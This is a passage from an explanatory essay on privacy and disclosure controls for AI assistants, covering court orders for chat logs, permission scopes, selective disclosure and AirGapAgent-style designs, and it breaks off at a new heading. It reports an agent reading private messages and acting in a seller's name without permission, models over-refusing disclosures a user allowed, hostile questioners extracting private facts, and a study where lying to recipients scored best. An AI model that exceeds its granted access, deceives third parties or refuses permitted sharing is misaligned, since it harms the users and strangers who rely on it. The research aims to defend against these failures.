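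Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that reporting severe misconduct could in principle be right, but tells Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, partly because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough and society has no arrangements for receiving such reports. That seems the right default until people agree on who should receive an AI's accusation and how the accused could answer it. The assistant can still refuse to help with a fraud and tell the user why.

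The transmission principle for a tip line is that people volunteer information they believe is true. The police set this principle when they opened the line to the public, and the law supports it by punishing false reports. Anthropic's instructions to the model did not include this principle.

### Orders from a court

A court can override a user's choice to delete a conversation. In May 2025, federal magistrate judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had asked it to delete. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. The order exempted some business customers. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September, but the conversations it had already saved remained available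 for the lawsuit.

The publishers then asked for a sample of 20 million conversations, chosen at random from about two years of use. OpenAI had itself suggested a sample of that size when the publishers wanted 120 million. It later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, and argued that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. If so, the number of relevant conversations would be at most:

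20,000,000 × 0.0001 = 2,000

Both sides could use this figure. Nearly 20 million conversations would go to the publishers' lawyers for no direct purpose, but 2,000 examples would be substantial evidence. Conversations that contain no articles also help show how much of ChatGPT's use competes with newspapers, and a search for known passages would miss them.

In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to remove identifying details from the whole sample and then produce it. She accepted that users had a real privacy interest but treated it as one factor to weigh against the relevance of the evidence. OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who upheld the order in January 2026. He rejected a comparison with secretly recorded telephone calls because users had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily and the company held them lawfully.

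The users were not parties to the lawsuit and nobody asked for their consent, so a strict control theorist would have to call the disclosure a violation. Contextual integrity allows courts to compel evidence, because they could hardly settle disputes if any witness or bystander could refuse, but the particular disclosure must suit that purpose. It counts in the disclosure's favour that a protective order limited who could see the conversations and what they could do with them, and that software removed names, which changed the type of information. However, someone who pastes in a letter about a divorce may still be recognisable from the story. I find the random sample easier to defend than the earlier order to keep everything, which overrode millions of people's deletion requests before anyone knew whether their conversations mattered.

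Stein's reasoning about voluntary disclosure is close to the old idea of privacy as secrecy. Courts make exceptions for certain relationships. For example, communications with a lawyer are usually privileged, meaning that a court cannot demand them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that conversations with AI should have similar protection, but the law does not generally provide it. In February 2026 another New York judge, Jed Rakoff, held that prosecutors could use documents in which a fraud defendant had worked through his defence with Claude. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic had told the defendant in its privacy policy that it might disclose his data to the authorities.

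Nissenbaum's theory gives some support to Altman's proposal. People who ask a chatbot about symptoms or a criminal charge need to speak as frankly as they would to a professional, and fear of a subpoena may stop them. But lawyers and doctors earn their privilege partly by accepting duties that an outside body enforces, and Christakis notes that nothing resembling professional secrecy binds chatbot providers. A broad privilege would also let a company keep evidence of its product's failings out of court by claiming to protect its customers. A narrower privilege, belonging to the user and covering only requests for medical or legal help, would avoid most of these problems.

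The transmission principle here is legal compulsion. The judges in this case set its terms under federal rules of evidence and procedure, and neither OpenAI nor its users could refuse. A provider has some influence earlier, because a court cannot obtain a conversation the company never stored.

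## How can detailed disclosure controls be built into an assistant?

An assistant cannot reveal a fact it never received, so the simplest disclosure controls limit what it can read. Others apply when the assistant is about to send something. In the most demanding designs, the model that writes the messages does not decide what to share.

### Permission to read

Most assistants access email and calendar accounts through OAuth, a standard that lets one service use an account at another without receiving the password. The assistant sends the user to the account's sign-in page, which lists the kinds of access the assistant is requesting, called scopes. If the user agrees, the account service issues a token, a string of characters that the assistant attaches to each later request. The service rejects any request outside the approved scopes.

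A narrow scope can prevent a disclosure. Google Calendar has one scope for reading events and another that shows only when the user is busy. An assistant with the second can find a free hour for a pickup, but it can't tell the buyer that the user is at a cancer clinic until six, because it can't read the event. Phones similarly let users give an app their approximate location instead of the exact one, or a few selected photos instead of the whole library.

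If the assistant has the broader scope, the token does not limit what it does with the events it reads. In Nissenbaum's terms there are two flows:

(calendar service, assistant, user, appointments, with the user's permission)

(assistant, buyer, user, appointments, on request)

A user who lets an assistant read their calendar has not agreed to let it share their appointments with other people. That sharing is a separate flow of information, with a different sender, recipient and transmission principle. A scope for sending email does not show that the user agreed to it, because the scope lets the assistant send anything to anyone. An assistant with both scopes can put any appointment in any message, although the user may have had good reasons to grant each scope.

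In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, in which a customer wants a program to work on confidential data but wants to be sure it will not pass the data to anyone else. Solving it requires controlling what information leaves the program, as well as who may open a file.

An extension to OAuth published in 2023 can provide some of these controls by letting an app request permission for one specific act, such as a payment of a stated amount to a named payee. But the service that holds the account has to support such requests, and it can only enforce limits on what happens inside the account. Once an assistant has copied an address from a profile, the profile's owner cannot use OAuth to control where the address goes.

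Permission screens also tend to name technical functions, which can hide what information the user is sharing. Few people who gave Muse access to their Android notifications would have guessed that this included the text of their Signal messages.

### Apple's new controls for the Mac

The broadest permission on a Mac is Full Disk Access, which Apple provides mainly so that backup programs can copy everything. It gives a program access to files, mail, messages and browsing history together. *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening* (Tsai, 2026) explains why many other programs ask for it too. Tsai develops a spam filter that needs the user's mail but not their messages or browsing history, and macOS did not let him request only the mail. Users also could not see what a program had done with its access.

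On 2 October 2026 Apple announced that users would be able to grant this access only through "very explicit user action", citing the growing abilities of AI agents as a reason. *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the announcement included no date and no details of the controls. The announcement came shortly after Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, wrote that Muse had monitored the notifications on his Mac, including those from Messages, without his permission. According to Grantham-Philips, Meta's spokesperson replied that a user would have to turn on both Full Disk Access and a separate Messages connector in Muse, but Aten said he had done neither.

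The controls appeared on 16 November in a test version of macOS 27.3, and *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes the steps. When a user adds a program to the list, the default button is now "Choose Folders". To grant everything, the user has to click "Bypass System Protections", then a red button for each type of data, then "Turn On Full Disk Access", and finally enter a password and confirm again.

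Apple also divided a second broad permission, which had let a program send email, record the screen and control any other program. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) quotes a report that users will be able to choose which apps an automation tool can reach, such as Mail but not Messages. This may matter more for Muse than the change to disk access, because Muse did not need disk access to read Signal messages in Reuters' test on a Mac.

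At first, programs could not tell macOS which folders they needed, so users had to find out from the developer. The next test version let programs request particular sensitive folders (Pandey, 2026, *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*). That version's prompts also show how many emails or messages a program could read (Levytam, 2026, *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access*). The number is useful because it shows how much information is at stake. A user thinking of one recent email may hesitate on seeing a count in the tens of thousands.

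Permissions that users granted before the update remain in effect, so anyone who gave an agent access to the whole disk in September will keep sharing it until they change the setting. The new controls also still cover only what an agent can read. Tsai limits where his data can go with a separate program that blocks most apps from using the network, but that would not work for an agent whose job is to send messages.

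### Asking before sending

An assistant can ask the user to confirm a disclosure before making it. The assistant prepares a message or fills in a form, but sends nothing until the user approves it. The user can judge the recipient, wording and timing together, and can take account of things the assistant doesn't know.

When an assistant asks the user to approve a message before sending it, an ordinary program should display the exact text and recipient. If the model itself describes the message, it may leave out the part the user would object to. The approval should apply only to the displayed text, so that the assistant can't change the message afterward. Searches that contain personal details should be displayed and approved in the same way.

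Asking the user to confirm every message soon becomes impractical. If someone is selling a keyboard and their assistant sends six messages to each of ten interested people, the seller has to approve 60 messages. Confirming only the messages that contain a home address might take one approval, but it requires a reliable way to recognise those messages. Users may also approve prompts without reading them carefully.

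Current products combine read permissions with confirmation steps. Muse has task-by-task permissions and checks before sensitive actions, and users can delete their message history with it. OpenAI's dots, released in late September 2026, can work inside ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams. Users can turn off memory sharing with ChatGPT and ask OpenAI to show or correct their personal data, although their rights depend on where they live.

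Both agents run on cloud computers, as Grantham-Philips notes, so the controls on a user's phone or Mac stop applying once the agent has read something. The settings mostly determine what an agent may read, remember or do. To set a condition like Robb's, about who may learn a particular fact and when, the user still has to instruct the agent in words.

### Proving one fact without the rest

For some requests, an assistant can prove what the recipient needs to know without revealing the underlying fact. For example, a shop that sells wine needs to know that a customer is old enough, but not their birth date. Digital credentials make this possible through selective disclosure, which lets the holder of a signed document reveal some entries and hide the others.

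In one common method, used in the SD-JWT standard, an issuer such as a licensing office lists facts about the holder, including a separate entry for whether the holder is over 18. The issuer adds a random number, called a salt, to each entry and computes a hash, a short code that is easy to calculate from the entry and salt but practically impossible to reverse. It then signs the list of hashes and gives it to the holder, along with the entries and their salts.

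To buy the wine, the holder sends the shop the signed list, the over-18 entry and that entry's salt. The shop calculates:

*H*(salt, "over 18", yes)

Here *H* is the hash function. If the result appears in the signed list, the shop knows that the issuer vouched for the entry, and it learns nothing about the other entries. Without the salt, the shop could discover a hidden birth date by hashing all of the about 36,500 dates in a century and looking for a match.

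Selective disclosure suits AI assistants well because a digital wallet can send the proof directly, without the model having to handle the birth date. A stranger then cannot talk the model into revealing it. EU law gives member countries until the end of 2026 to offer their residents a wallet with selective disclosure.

The shop can still demand the full birth date and refuse to sell without it. Two shops that compare records may also recognise the same signed list and conclude that they share a customer. Issuers can prevent this by supplying many single-use copies, or by using more advanced proofs that never show the signed list. A larger limitation is that credentials only cover facts that an issuer has certified, and no issuer certifies that a seller will be at home at nine. The courier who delivers the wine also still needs the address.

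### Less precise answers

In ordinary conversation, people can reveal less by answering vaguely. In *Say Something Else*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works when a language model writes the reply. They define information sufficiency as the task of achieving the user's goal while revealing as little private information as possible.

Suppose an employee needs Thursday off for a job interview and the supervisor asks why. The assistant could withhold the reason and repeat the request. It could generalise the reason to a professional appointment. Or it could substitute a false reason, such as a visit to the dentist. Xiao and colleagues call this substitution pseudonymisation.

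They ran 792 such scenarios with seven models, under each of these strategies and with no protection, which made 22,176 conversations. Another model played the recipient and asked two ordinary follow-up questions. A model then read the conversation and tried to guess each private fact. The score for a conversation was:

score = (1 − leakage) × usefulness

A correct guess counted as leakage of 1, a guess in the right category as 0.5, and any other result as 0. If there were several private facts, leakage was the average of their values. Usefulness combined ratings of how well the reply achieved the user's goal and how well it satisfied the recipient. If a reply revealed only the category of a single private fact and had a usefulness of 0.8, its score would be 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

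| Strategy | Average score | Rise in exact guesses after follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|
| False substitute | 0.764 | 3.9 percentage points |
| Withholding | 0.730 | 8.3 percentage points |
| No protection | 0.694 | 6.2 percentage points |
| Less precise answer | 0.664 | 11.8 percentage points |

Less precise answers scored worse than no protection. A vague reply narrowed down the possibilities and suggested that the sender was hiding something, so the recipient asked again, and the models then tended to give answers closer to the truth.

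The success of false substitutes is harder to act on, because the score does not measure honesty and the assistant in the example lies to the supervisor. An assistant that may not deceive a seller about its user's budget should not invent a dental appointment either, at least without the user's instruction. Withholding leaked less than lying with all seven models, but false substitutes scored higher because their replies were more useful. If lying is ruled out, withholding scores best, but its advantage is small. Differences between scenarios accounted for 98.4% of the variation in scores, and the choice of strategy for only 1.0%.

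The result is also limited as evidence about marketplace sales. Xiao and colleagues studied facts that the user wanted to hide, so they counted even the right category as a partial leak. When a seller names only the neighbourhood, the buyer has no reason to press for more until the sale is agreed, because the buyer doesn't expect to know more before then.

### Separating the data from the conversation

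Whatever strategy the assistant follows, a model with access to all of its user's data may still reveal it when someone asks persuasively. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024) reduced this risk by dividing the work between two models. The first receives the user's task and all of the user's data, and selects what the task needs. It never receives messages from the third party. The second model exchanges messages with the third party but has only the selected data. If the third party asks for something else, the second model cannot supply it, and the request can go to the user, who may approve that one item.

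The test used 20 fictional users, each with 26 facts such as allergies and religion, and eight tasks such as booking a table or answering a recruiter. Gemini Ultra, a Google model of the time, labelled each fact as appropriate or inappropriate for each task, and the researchers checked the labels by hand. A third party then asked for the facts one at a time. Some questions were plain, while hostile ones came with an invented story meant to make sharing seem appropriate. These are the results for an easier set of 20 facts and six tasks:

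| Model | Design | Needed facts shared | Private facts withheld, plain questions | Private facts withheld, hostile questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | One model | 99% | 94% | 45% |
| Gemini Ultra | AirGapAgent | 89% | 97% | 97% |
| GPT-4 | One model | 80% | 94% | 31% |
| GPT-4 | AirGapAgent | 79% | 97% | 87% |

The figures for needed facts come from plain questions. With honest third parties, the division improved privacy by only about three points, and with Gemini Ultra it reduced useful sharing by ten points. It helped mainly against hostile questions. The models are now old, so the size of the gap may have changed, but the protection still works because no story can make the second model reveal a fact it does not have.

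The first model can still select too much. According to the labels, none of the eight tasks required a home address, yet the first model passed it on 17% of the time. Vague instructions caused much larger errors. When the first model knew only the general area of a task, such as health or scheduling, the share of private facts withheld fell from 97% to 69% on plain questions. A general instruction to run a Marketplace account would likewise give the first model very little to help it decide what to leave out.

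AirGapAgent would also have struggled with Robb's sale. Collecting a keyboard from someone's home requires an address, so the first model would be right to select it. The second model could then give it to anyone who asked. A designer would have to divide the sale into two tasks, answering enquiries and arranging an agreed pickup, and release the address only for the pickup.

Sahra Ghalebikesabi and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a more selective check in 2024. Before the assistant shares anything, a model fills in an information flow card with the features that contextual integrity treats as relevant, including the recipient, the data subject and the type of information. It then uses the card to judge whether the flow is appropriate. The researchers tested this on common web forms, where people had marked what an assistant should fill in, and found that models prompted to reason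 this way performed well. An agent buying a lamp would consider the birthday and address fields separately, and could leave the birthday blank.

A card also gives the user something to inspect afterwards, which a bare refusal or disclosure doesn't. But a language model still makes the judgement, and it can describe a flow correctly on the card yet wrongly approve it. Researchers have also tried training models to make this judgement better, instead of limiting what the models can do.

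Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) designed two firewalls for assistants that negotiate with other people's agents. One converts each incoming message into a fixed format with a limited set of fields, so a travel company's agent can send the assistant a price and a date but not a sales pitch. The other reduces the user's data to the level of detail the task permits, for example by replacing a calendar of appointments with a list of free days. The software derives its rules from earlier conversations about the same kind of task.

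They tested the firewalls in simulated travel planning, in which some outside agents tried to obtain personal details or interfere with the user's plans. The firewalls substantially reduced both problems, and the assistant could still adapt its plans. However, a fixed format leaves out any information it has no field for. If a hotel's lift was broken and the format had no field for this, a guest in a wheelchair would not find out. The user also has little direct control over either firewall, since the developer controls the format.

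### Checking before the model sees anything

In all of these designs, a language model still helps decide what is appropriate. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) removes the model from that decision. The system is for organisations such as clinics, where staff ask an assistant to find documents. Someone with authority over the records first writes the policy. Each document is labelled with whom it concerns, how sensitive it is and which roles may receive it.

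When a doctor asks the assistant a question, the system first looks up the identifiers of documents that might help. For each document, a simple program called the gate checks whether the doctor is acting in a medical role, whether that role appears on the document's label and, for most personal records, whether the doctor is assigned to that patient. The gate blocks the document unless every condition holds. The system fetches the permitted documents only after this check, then gives them to the model. The gate doesn't use the wording of the question, so rephrasing it cannot change the result of the check.

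The researchers tested the gate on every combination of 24 fictional people and 105 documents, for a total of 2,520 flows. Its decisions matched the written policy every time, permitting 259 flows and refusing 2,261. This confirms only that the program works as designed, because it would have applied a bad policy just as accurately.

Labelling every document by hand is slow, so the researchers also had six language models write the labels, one of them in two configurations. The resulting labels released between 9 and 64 flows that the policy prohibited and blocked between 26 and 100 that it allowed. GPT-5.4's labels released the fewest prohibited flows but also blocked the most allowed ones, so staff lost access to 39% of what they were entitled to see.

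The models were fairly good at recognising what kind of information a document contained, and matched the official label on 78% to 86% of documents. They matched the list of permitted roles on only 23% to 80%. When a model labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions changed. Thornton and colleagues argue that more capable models would not solve this, because no one can tell from a document's contents alone who should receive it. For example, a model can't tell from a blood test result whether a particular clinic lets its billing staff see blood tests. The official labels reflect very limited expert input, so two human experts may also have disagreed in some of these cases.

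A personal assistant would need a different arrangement, because the gate gives the assistant the same access as the person asking. If Robb asks, the gate should release his own address, and nothing would then stop the assistant from sending it to a buyer. To protect Robb, the gate would have to apply the buyer's permissions whenever the assistant writes to the buyer.

### A rule for Robb's address

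With that change, a short rule could have covered Robb's sale:

```
information:  home_address
about:        user
recipient:    buyer
allow if:     offer.accepted_by = user
              and pickup.confirmed_by = user
              and pickup.status = active
              and recipient = pickup.buyer
otherwise:    send neighbourhood and notify user
```

Suppose a buyer asks where to collect the keyboard. The model that writes the messages does not have the address, so it drafts a reply with a placeholder. A separate program checks the rule before filling in the placeholder. The first condition fails because the agent, not Robb, accepted the offer. The program sends the buyer the name of the neighbourhood and prompts Robb to confirm whether he accepts the offer and will be at home at nine.

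If Robb taps yes, the program records that he accepted the offer, that he confirmed the pickup, and that this buyer is the one coming. The next time the buyer asks, all four conditions hold and the program inserts the address. A second buyer who asks that evening doesn't get it, because the last condition isn't met. If Robb cancels, the pickup is no longer active and the first buyer can't get the address either.

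This is close to the condition expressed with "since" in temporal logic, but it also specifies whose confirmation counts. The agent cannot satisfy the rule by agreeing to a pickup in Robb's name, provided that only Robb's tap can change those records. The rule would offer no protection if the model could change them itself.

The model must also have no other source for the address. Otherwise, it might find the address in an old email and type it into a message without using the placeholder. The program could search outgoing text for the address, but it would probably miss a photograph that showed the house number, or directions to the blue door opposite the station. Once the buyer has the address, the rule doesn't limit what they do with it.

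Most people who sell things from home want roughly the same condition, so Meta could have made it the default for Marketplace, and Robb would not have had to write any of it himself. Sellers could still change the default. A seller with a shop could give the address to everyone, and a seller who felt unsafe could give a public meeting place instead.

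## Can people manage detailed controls, and can software predict their choices?

A default rule like the one for Robb's address protects people who never open a settings page, but no default suits everyone. One traveller wants an assistant to tell the hotel about a disability, and another would rather it didn't. An assistant that could disclose thousands of different things therefore has to find out which disclosures its user would accept. It can ask each time, or it can try to predict the answers from a few examples. Phone makers faced the same choice years earlier, and researchers have studied the results.

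### Permissions on phones

When people installed an app, early versions of Android asked them to approve everything it might do. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) lent 36 people modified phones for a week to see what apps did with this approval. The phones recorded 27 million uses of permissions, about three-quarters of them when the person had no sign that the app was running. On an average day, apps obtained a participant's location, text messages or browsing history about 5,100 times, or once every 17 seconds. The phone's GPS icon appeared for only 0.04% of the location requests.

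Participants later looked at screenshots of what they had been doing when an app made a sensitive request. They would have blocked 35% of the 423 requests they reviewed, and 30 of the 36 people would have blocked at least one. Their most common complaint was that the app didn't need the data to function. "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am," one of them said. This is close to how Nissenbaum expects people to judge a flow of information, which is by its context. The same person might happily share their location with a map app.

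People can't answer a prompt every 17 seconds, so Android's makers settled on asking the first time an app requested a particular type of data and applying that answer to every later request. This policy ignores changes in circumstances, so someone who lets an app use their location to find a restaurant also lets it record where they sleep.

Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, measured how well people's first answers predicted their later ones. In early 2016 they followed 131 Android users for about a month. Roughly once a day, the phone described something an app had just accessed and asked whether the person would have allowed it. People wanted to refuse 60% of the time. Just over half of them, called Defaulters, allowed or refused almost everything. The rest, called Contextuals, varied their answers, partly according to whether the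 app was visible at the time. A first answer predicted 93% of a typical Defaulter's later answers but only 64% of a typical Contextual's.

The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to predict each answer from the circumstances of the request and the person's earlier decisions. These are the median results:

| Policy | Prompts per person | Decisions that differed from the person's answer |
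|---|---|---|
| Allow everything after installation | 0 | 75% |
| Predict from phone habits and other people's answers | 0 | 25% |
| Ask the first time an app wants a type of data | 12 | 15% |
| Ask 12 times, then predict | 12 | 3% |

Prediction worked far better with the same number of interruptions. But for ten of the 131 people, the classifier still matched only about 60% of their answers after 12 prompts.

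In that study the answers had no effect on the phone, so people lost nothing by refusing. Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues (2018), in *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)*, repeated the test with 37 people on phones that enforced the decisions. When the software refused an app, it usually supplied harmless fake data so the app would keep working. An app denied the microphone, for example, received a loop of whale song. The classifier matched 90% of people's answers when it ran on the phone, and a version on a more powerful computer matched 95%, compared with 80% for asking on first use.

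Participants refused only 24% of the prompts this time. Differences between the two groups and their apps may explain the lower rate, but people may also refuse less when refusing could break something they want to use, which is a reason to be careful with surveys in which nothing is at stake. Interviews afterwards showed that nearly a third of participants had not known that a first answer covers all later requests. They thought they were agreeing once, or for one session, much as Robb assumed that Muse would still check with him.

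Users' choices are easier to predict for phone permissions than for assistants, because a stranger can ask an assistant anything. The 2018 system handled only 24 permissions, and apps requested the same ones repeatedly, so it could predict many of a user's choices from a dozen answers.

### The effect of feeling in control

People given more control over their information may reveal more of it. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2010) tested this in three online survey experiments with students at a North American university. They varied how much control the students had over the publication of their answers, but not who could read the answers afterwards or what readers could do with them. Students with more control over publication were more willing to reveal sensitive facts. When chance decided whether a profile would appear online, students revealed less,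 although strangers were then less likely to see it. In the published article, Brandimarte and colleagues concluded that added control can leave people more exposed than before if they reveal enough extra in response.

An assistant's permission screen could have the same effect. A user who has carefully chosen which folders the assistant may read might feel safe enough to connect their medical records, though those settings don't limit what a recipient later does with the information. The experiments support Hartzog's warning that companies can profit from offering choices. But some of the students may have been glad to share more once they could decide what to publish, so the experiments don't show that control is bad for people. The danger comes from controls that cover less than users think they do. In the 2018 phone study, 44% of participants said the prompts made them feel in control,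 and the phone did enforce their answers.

### What people allow an assistant to share

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 203 American adults to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 permission questions about tasks such as booking a flight or retrieving last year's tax details. For each piece of data the assistant requested, they could choose to share it always, share it this time but be asked again, refuse this time but be asked again, or never share it. Five of the 20 questions included data that the task did not need. The researchers warned participants that the assistant might request more data than it needed, and opened the survey with questions about privacy to make them wary.

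On average, participants chose "always share" 34% of the time and "never share" 11% of the time. The other 55% of their answers told the assistant to ask again. This complicates efforts to automate these decisions, because those answers gave the assistant no standing instruction to follow.

Answers varied widely with the subject of the task. "Always share" made up 56% of answers about entertainment but 22% of those about finance. Answers also varied within a subject, so a single "travel" setting would have missed large differences. Participants gave standing permission for 44% of travel requests involving a calendar but only 18% of those involving a cloud drive, from which the assistant would fetch passport scans and visas.

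Participants were fairly consistent within a subject area. About 85% allowed everything or refused everything in entertainment, and a similar share did so for smart-home devices. In shopping, finance and travel, between 32% and 44% did. Participants also resembled one another to some extent. About 70% of pairs who saw the same requests had similar preferences for at least 60% of the data types. Almost everyone agreed about music listening history, but participants split nearly evenly over account credentials and employment details. A good default could therefore suit most users for music history, but any default for employment details would be wrong for almost half of them.

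Participants were poor at recognizing requests for more data than a task required. Wu and colleagues had also asked them which data was necessary, and compared their answers with what they allowed. Participants shared unnecessary items about 78% of the time when they wrongly thought the items were necessary, and 38% of the time even when they correctly judged them unnecessary. They also withheld Social Security numbers in 46% of cases where the task required one, and nobody got every item right.

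"Right" here means matching the researchers' own list of what each task needed, a narrower test than Nissenbaum's. Participants often shared the name of their workspace on Slack, an office messaging service, when the task didn't call for it, and many of them probably didn't care. The 78% figure is more troubling, because these people were trying to share only what was needed and misjudged what that was. More prompts of the same kind would not have helped them, because they needed to know what the assistant would use the data for.

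### How well software predicts the answers

Wu and colleagues then built a system to answer requests on the user's behalf. It gave a language model the person's earlier decisions, age group, education, and attitudes to AI and privacy. It combined this with collaborative filtering, which finds people who made similar choices, as shops do to recommend products. In a test, the system matched 85.1% of 7,563 decisions by 181 participants. Its high-confidence predictions were 94.4% accurate but covered only 25.9% of the requests.

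The test used only the "always" and "never" answers. It left out the 55% in which people had wanted the assistant to ask again, and those were probably harder to predict. The remaining answers were also lopsided:

5,244 ÷ 7,563 ≈ 69%

Users answered "always share" 69% of the time, so a program that shared everything would have matched 69% of their answers. Wu and colleagues' system did slightly worse, at 66.9%, when it had none of a person's earlier decisions. Giving it decisions on between one and four tasks raised this to 77.7%. With the full history, the system still shared 15% of the items that users had said it should never share.

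*PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well models can predict a person's answers from only a description of that person. It used the answers of 1,000 people from five earlier studies, including 200 of Wu and colleagues' participants. Nine models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were given each person's experience with AI, stated attitudes to privacy and sometimes demographics, and were asked to reproduce that person's answers. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 40.4%, compared with 36.3% when it had no information about the person. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and longer reasoning hardly helped.

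The gap between 40.4% and 85.1% looks worse than it is because Wu and colleagues' system only had to choose between yes and no. Most of the questions in PrivacySim had four or five possible answers, and choosing "often" when the person had said "usually" counted as wrong. The small gain from giving models information about the person is more informative. Models given only people's stated attitudes generally did worse than those given only their experience with AI, and Flemings and Annavaram attribute this to the familiar gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. Westin's measure of general concern had done no better in Martin and Nissenbaum's surveys. An assistant that asks new users how much they value privacy will probably learn less than one that observes a few of their real decisions.

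An assistant that knows a user's preference may still fail to follow it. In *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention*, Kim, Yang and Jung (2026) gave small language models a task, a fictional user's data and that user's written policy, such as permission to share contact details but nothing else. Gemma-3-4B shared 35% to 41% of what it should have withheld, depending on the policy. Qwen2.5-7B shared at most 7% of what it should have withheld, but refused to share 42% to 76% of what the user had allowed.

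Their remedy adjusts the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Kim and colleagues looked for the heads whose activity best indicated whether the policy permitted a disclosure, then changed that activity to steer the model towards answering or refusing, as the case required. Gemma's rate of wrongful sharing fell to between 4% and 14%, and Qwen's rate of wrongful refusals fell to between 19% and 33%. Larger models may well follow written policies better without this help, but small ones can run on the user's own device, which keeps the data away from the provider. Still, a user who has ruled out sharing a diagnosis would not be satisfied with a 4% failure rate, and a separate program that blocks the diagnosis would be safer.

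### Controls that disabled users wanted

Most of this research assumes that users want to make decisions about individual pieces of data, but some users already control what they disclose through how they word their requests, in finer detail than any menu allows. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled American adults about assistants with memory. When asked whether they had told an assistant about their disability, half first described an instruction rather than a diagnosis. A blind participant tells it to leave out stray asterisks, and a wheelchair user asks for accessible outings but has never named the condition behind the request.

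Memory disrupted this because assistants brought up facts where they didn't belong, though seven participants welcomed not having to explain themselves each time. One participant had told an assistant that caregivers prepare things in the morning. Now, whenever it recommends a glass of water before bed, it adds that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap, even if no caregiver is there. The participant has given up correcting it and scrolls past the line.

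The interviewer suggested a switch on each message that would tell the assistant whether to remember it. Four of the eight people who discussed the idea rejected it. One said she would never notice what the assistant was saving and so would never use the switch. Another objected that nobody can know in advance when a fact will be relevant: "Can you define when those occur? I can't define that." Contextual integrity explains this difficulty well, because whether a later use is appropriate depends on a task and a recipient that don't exist yet when the user types the message.

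Participants were more interested in deciding which conversations could draw on a fact, how long the assistant kept it and who could see it. All five who discussed a visible record of stored information liked the idea. One participant cared only about who could get into the account. Twelve interviews are too few to establish how common these views are, and the interviewer had proposed several of the designs. But the interviews suggest that people can have detailed control without making a decision about every item. Taheri and colleagues also found that manually keeping facts from one context out of another, with separate accounts or regular checks of the assistant's memory, took effort that mainly the most technically skilled participants could manage.

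### Is a predicted yes still the user's choice?

Even if software always predicted a user's choices correctly, one could object that a predicted "yes" is not permission, because the user has not chosen anything. The objection is strongest against collaborative filtering, where an assistant might send out a user's employment history because strangers with similar habits would have sent theirs. The GDPR's requirement of a clear affirmative act supports the objection.

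Defenders reply that users can review and correct what the software does. The phones in the 2018 study had a screen that listed recent decisions and let people set an app's access to always, only while in use, or never. These settings overrode the classifier. Wu and colleagues want uncertain cases to go to the user, who could also revoke earlier permissions. On this view, the user has chosen the arrangement and remains in charge of it, like an employer who lets a secretary use their judgement and corrects occasional mistakes.

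Like Birnhack's continuing control, that reply works for access that an app keeps using, but not for a message already sent to a stranger. The volume of decisions also weakens the reply. In the 2018 study, the software refused more than 2,000 requests per participant per day, far more than anyone could check, so a user's failure to object may only mean that they never looked.

If a restaurant asks whether a guest would prefer a table outside, an assistant that can reliably predict the answer has little need to ask the guest. But the user with multiple sclerosis has to decide for herself whom to tell, and an assistant that tells a friend takes that decision from her, even if it correctly predicted that she would tell them. It could instead use the prediction to draft a reply and send it only once she approves.

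Predicted refusals are easier to defend than predicted approvals, because the user can still share the information later. But a wrong refusal can also do harm. If an assistant withholds a guest's need for a step-free room, the guest may be unable to get into the shower.

### When an interruption is worthwhile

Wu and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of the trade-off. Out of every 100 requests to which participants gave a standing answer, the possible policies would produce these results:

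| Policy | Prompts | Decisions that differ from the user's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | 100 | 0 |
| Predict when confident, otherwise ask | 74 | 1 or 2 |
| Predict everything, using earlier answers | 0 | 15 |
| Predict everything, without earlier answers | 0 | 33 |
| Share everything | 0 | 31 |

The zero for asking every time holds only if people answer the hundredth prompt as carefully as the first, which they almost certainly would not. Asking only when uncertain is the most attractive policy in principle, but here it still interrupts the user for about three-quarters of requests, whereas on phones it needed only a dozen prompts. An assistant that deals with the same clinic and the same grocer every month might need nearly as few prompts as on phones, while one that handles enquiries from strangers would probably interrupt the user at a rate closer to the one in the table.

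Confidence is also an incomplete test of when to ask. Let *p* be the probability that the prediction is right, and let *L* be the harm of a wrong disclosure, measured in the number of interruptions the user would accept to avoid it. Leaving aside the cost of wrong refusals, the assistant should ask whenever:

(1 − *p*) × *L* > 1

The confident predictions were 94.4% accurate, so asking is worthwhile if *L* is greater than about 18. Few people would put up with 18 prompts to stop a shop learning what music they like, so the assistant can guess, but most would accept far more to keep a stranger from turning up unexpectedly at their home. Even if a predictor had been almost certain that Robb, like most people who sell from home, was willing to give buyers his address, Muse should still have asked him, because his past choices could not have shown whether he would be in at nine that evening.

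## How well do language models judge what to share?

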